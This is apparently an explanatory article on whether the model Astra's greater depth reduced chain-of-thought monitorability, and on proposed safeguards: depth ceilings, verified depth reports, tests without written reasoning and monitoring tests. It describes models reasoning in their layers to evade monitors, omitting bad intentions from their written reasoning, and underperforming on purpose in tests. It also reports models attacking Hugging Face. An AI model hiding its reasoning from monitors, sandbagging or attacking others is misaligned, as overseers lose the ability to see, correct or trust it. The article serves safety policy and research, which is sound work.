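First, the range of tasks that need little written reasoning is growing. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Second, a harmful task may need a long chain of thought but no incriminating sentences. Working out delivery times for a set of packages looks the same whether or not the packages are legal. A monitor might read and understand all of that reasoning without learning its purpose.

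### Whether greater depth made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the chain's content. Astra's control increased along with what it can do without writing, and it grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline in monitorability to this greater control on simpler tasks and to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

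Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Outsiders can't settle the question, as with Astra's better performance without a chain of thought.

Whether extra depth caused the decline matters for any safeguard based on depth. If OpenAI is right, a model can become much harder to monitor while D stays the same, and a limit on depth would not have prevented the decline. If extra depth was responsible, a calculation made before training could have given an early warning.

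### A ceiling on depth

The simplest safeguard would be a maximum value for D. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that an AI no longer relies mainly on text once it performs 100,000 serial operations without passing through text. By his count, one pass of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop about 250 times before reaching the limit.

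Roger's operations are much larger than the circuit steps in the bound. He counts about four operations per layer for GPT-3, which has 96 layers. The approximate formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives the same model a depth of about 8,000 circuit steps, so the ceiling is equivalent to about two million circuit steps. The deepest open models that write out their reasoning stay below 17,000, so developers could make models more than a hundred times deeper without breaking the rule. A model at the ceiling could do a task of a million circuit steps without writing anything.

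Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected that a hidden depth in the hundreds might already be concerning. He probably meant layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations in a pass. The no-CoT horizons somewhat support his objection. If 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, ten times as many would multiply it by more than 400, from three minutes to about 22 hours. This extrapolates far from an uncertain figure, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Even so, a ceiling that allows a 250-fold increase would offer little protection if the real rate were anywhere near this.

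The right ceiling also depends on which ability it is meant to limit. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one benchmark, much more than the 1.3 times per doubling. No theorem supplies a number, since the results about long inputs don't establish the length at which a real model must start writing out its reasoning, so any ceiling would have to come from judgement and testing.

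### Reporting depth and testing models directly

Redwood Research asks AI companies to report the depth of their models regularly and have an outside evaluator verify the figures, but it doesn't propose a fixed maximum depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The public would then find out if a company developed a much deeper model for internal use. Redwood also points out that a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has invested heavily in it.

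The evaluator might not have to see the design. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees might be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. This would protect trade secrets, but the figures would be only as reliable as the employees who give them.

A direct test measures what a particular model can do, rather than what the depth of its design allows. Redwood Research accepts tests without written reasoning in place of, or in addition to, reports on depth. A company would measure the model's general ability with and without a chain of thought, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Both scores normally rise as models improve. A warning sign would be a new method that raised the score without a chain of thought by much more than expected from past models.

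Such tests can detect changes that depth misses. They would pick up Astra's better performance without a chain whether it came from looping, better data or something else. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the tests are worth running, but see two problems with relying on them alone: nobody can run them until the model exists, and testers can't easily tell how much help to give it. A model with too little preparation may not try hard to find the answer without a chain, or may underperform on purpose. But too much training on similar questions may teach it new abilities, and the test would then overstate the risk.

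Independent researchers also cannot turn Astra's reasoning off, and OpenAI has no plans to release a setting that would let them, so they have to work with answers for which the interface reports no reasoning tokens.

Redwood Research also wants companies to test monitoring, and to let outside experts check the results and run their own experiments about every six months. The tests would include studying real cases of misbehaviour to look for the largest step of reasoning that the model did not write down. This is more relevant to a monitor than depth or a score on maths problems, because it shows how much reasoning went unwritten when a model misbehaved.

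| Safeguard | Earliest use | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on depth | Before training | A design that allows hidden reasoning longer than the limit | Short harmful reasoning, and better use of the same depth |
| Verified depth reports | Before training | Growth in depth, including in unreleased models | The same, and some communication between agents |
| Tests without written reasoning | After training | What the model can do in its layers, whatever the cause | Abilities that the test fails to bring out |
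| Tests of monitoring | After training | Whether monitors catch misbehaviour in the settings tested | Behaviour in other settings |

Depth is most useful for deciding which models to train, because none of the other evidence exists before training. Once a model is finished, a monitor can learn more from the direct tests. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to publish a policy in advance that explains which designs they regard as risky and what test results would convince them that such a design is safe to monitor.

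### How much to rely on limited depth

OpenAI defends Astra's design by saying it limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. If he is right, giving up a small amount of looping would reduce performance and do little to preserve monitoring.

Kahn also mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, though Huginn's results were much less favourable.

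Critics worry about where a small amount of looping might lead. Before Pachocki commented, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had warned that other companies might go further, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Verified depth reports could be one such specification.

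Sheffield and colleagues share the concern about scaling, and argue that low depth also helps keep a model's reasoning in writing. Developers often put some pressure on models, sometimes by accident, not to write down bad intentions. A model that has to write out its reasoning can't easily leave them out, but a much deeper model could stop writing them down and still act on them. On this view, a limit on depth is valuable because it makes other training mistakes less harmful, even though it guarantees nothing about any particular chain.

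Others think monitoring written reasoning is too fragile to rely on at any depth. Pachocki has also called it fragile. One critic, responding to the news about Astra, argued that the industry should not coordinate around such a brittle technique because it is an unsound basis for safety. Another suggested that people might judge the risks more accurately without a readable chain to reassure them, but admitted that it would clearly be worse to keep building stronger models with no monitoring at all.

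Monitoring has already been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. That use doesn't require a guarantee, because investigators can learn a lot from a chain the model didn't have to write, as long as they don't treat a chain that shows no problem as proof that there was none.

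OpenAI takes a similar position on Astra. It relies mainly on training the model to behave well, and treats monitoring as an extra safeguard that also shows how the model behaves. The company says it will not let monitorability fall further than a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it has not said what the limit is. It is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity, though Sheffield and colleagues expect such methods to work less well on models that reason at length in their layers.
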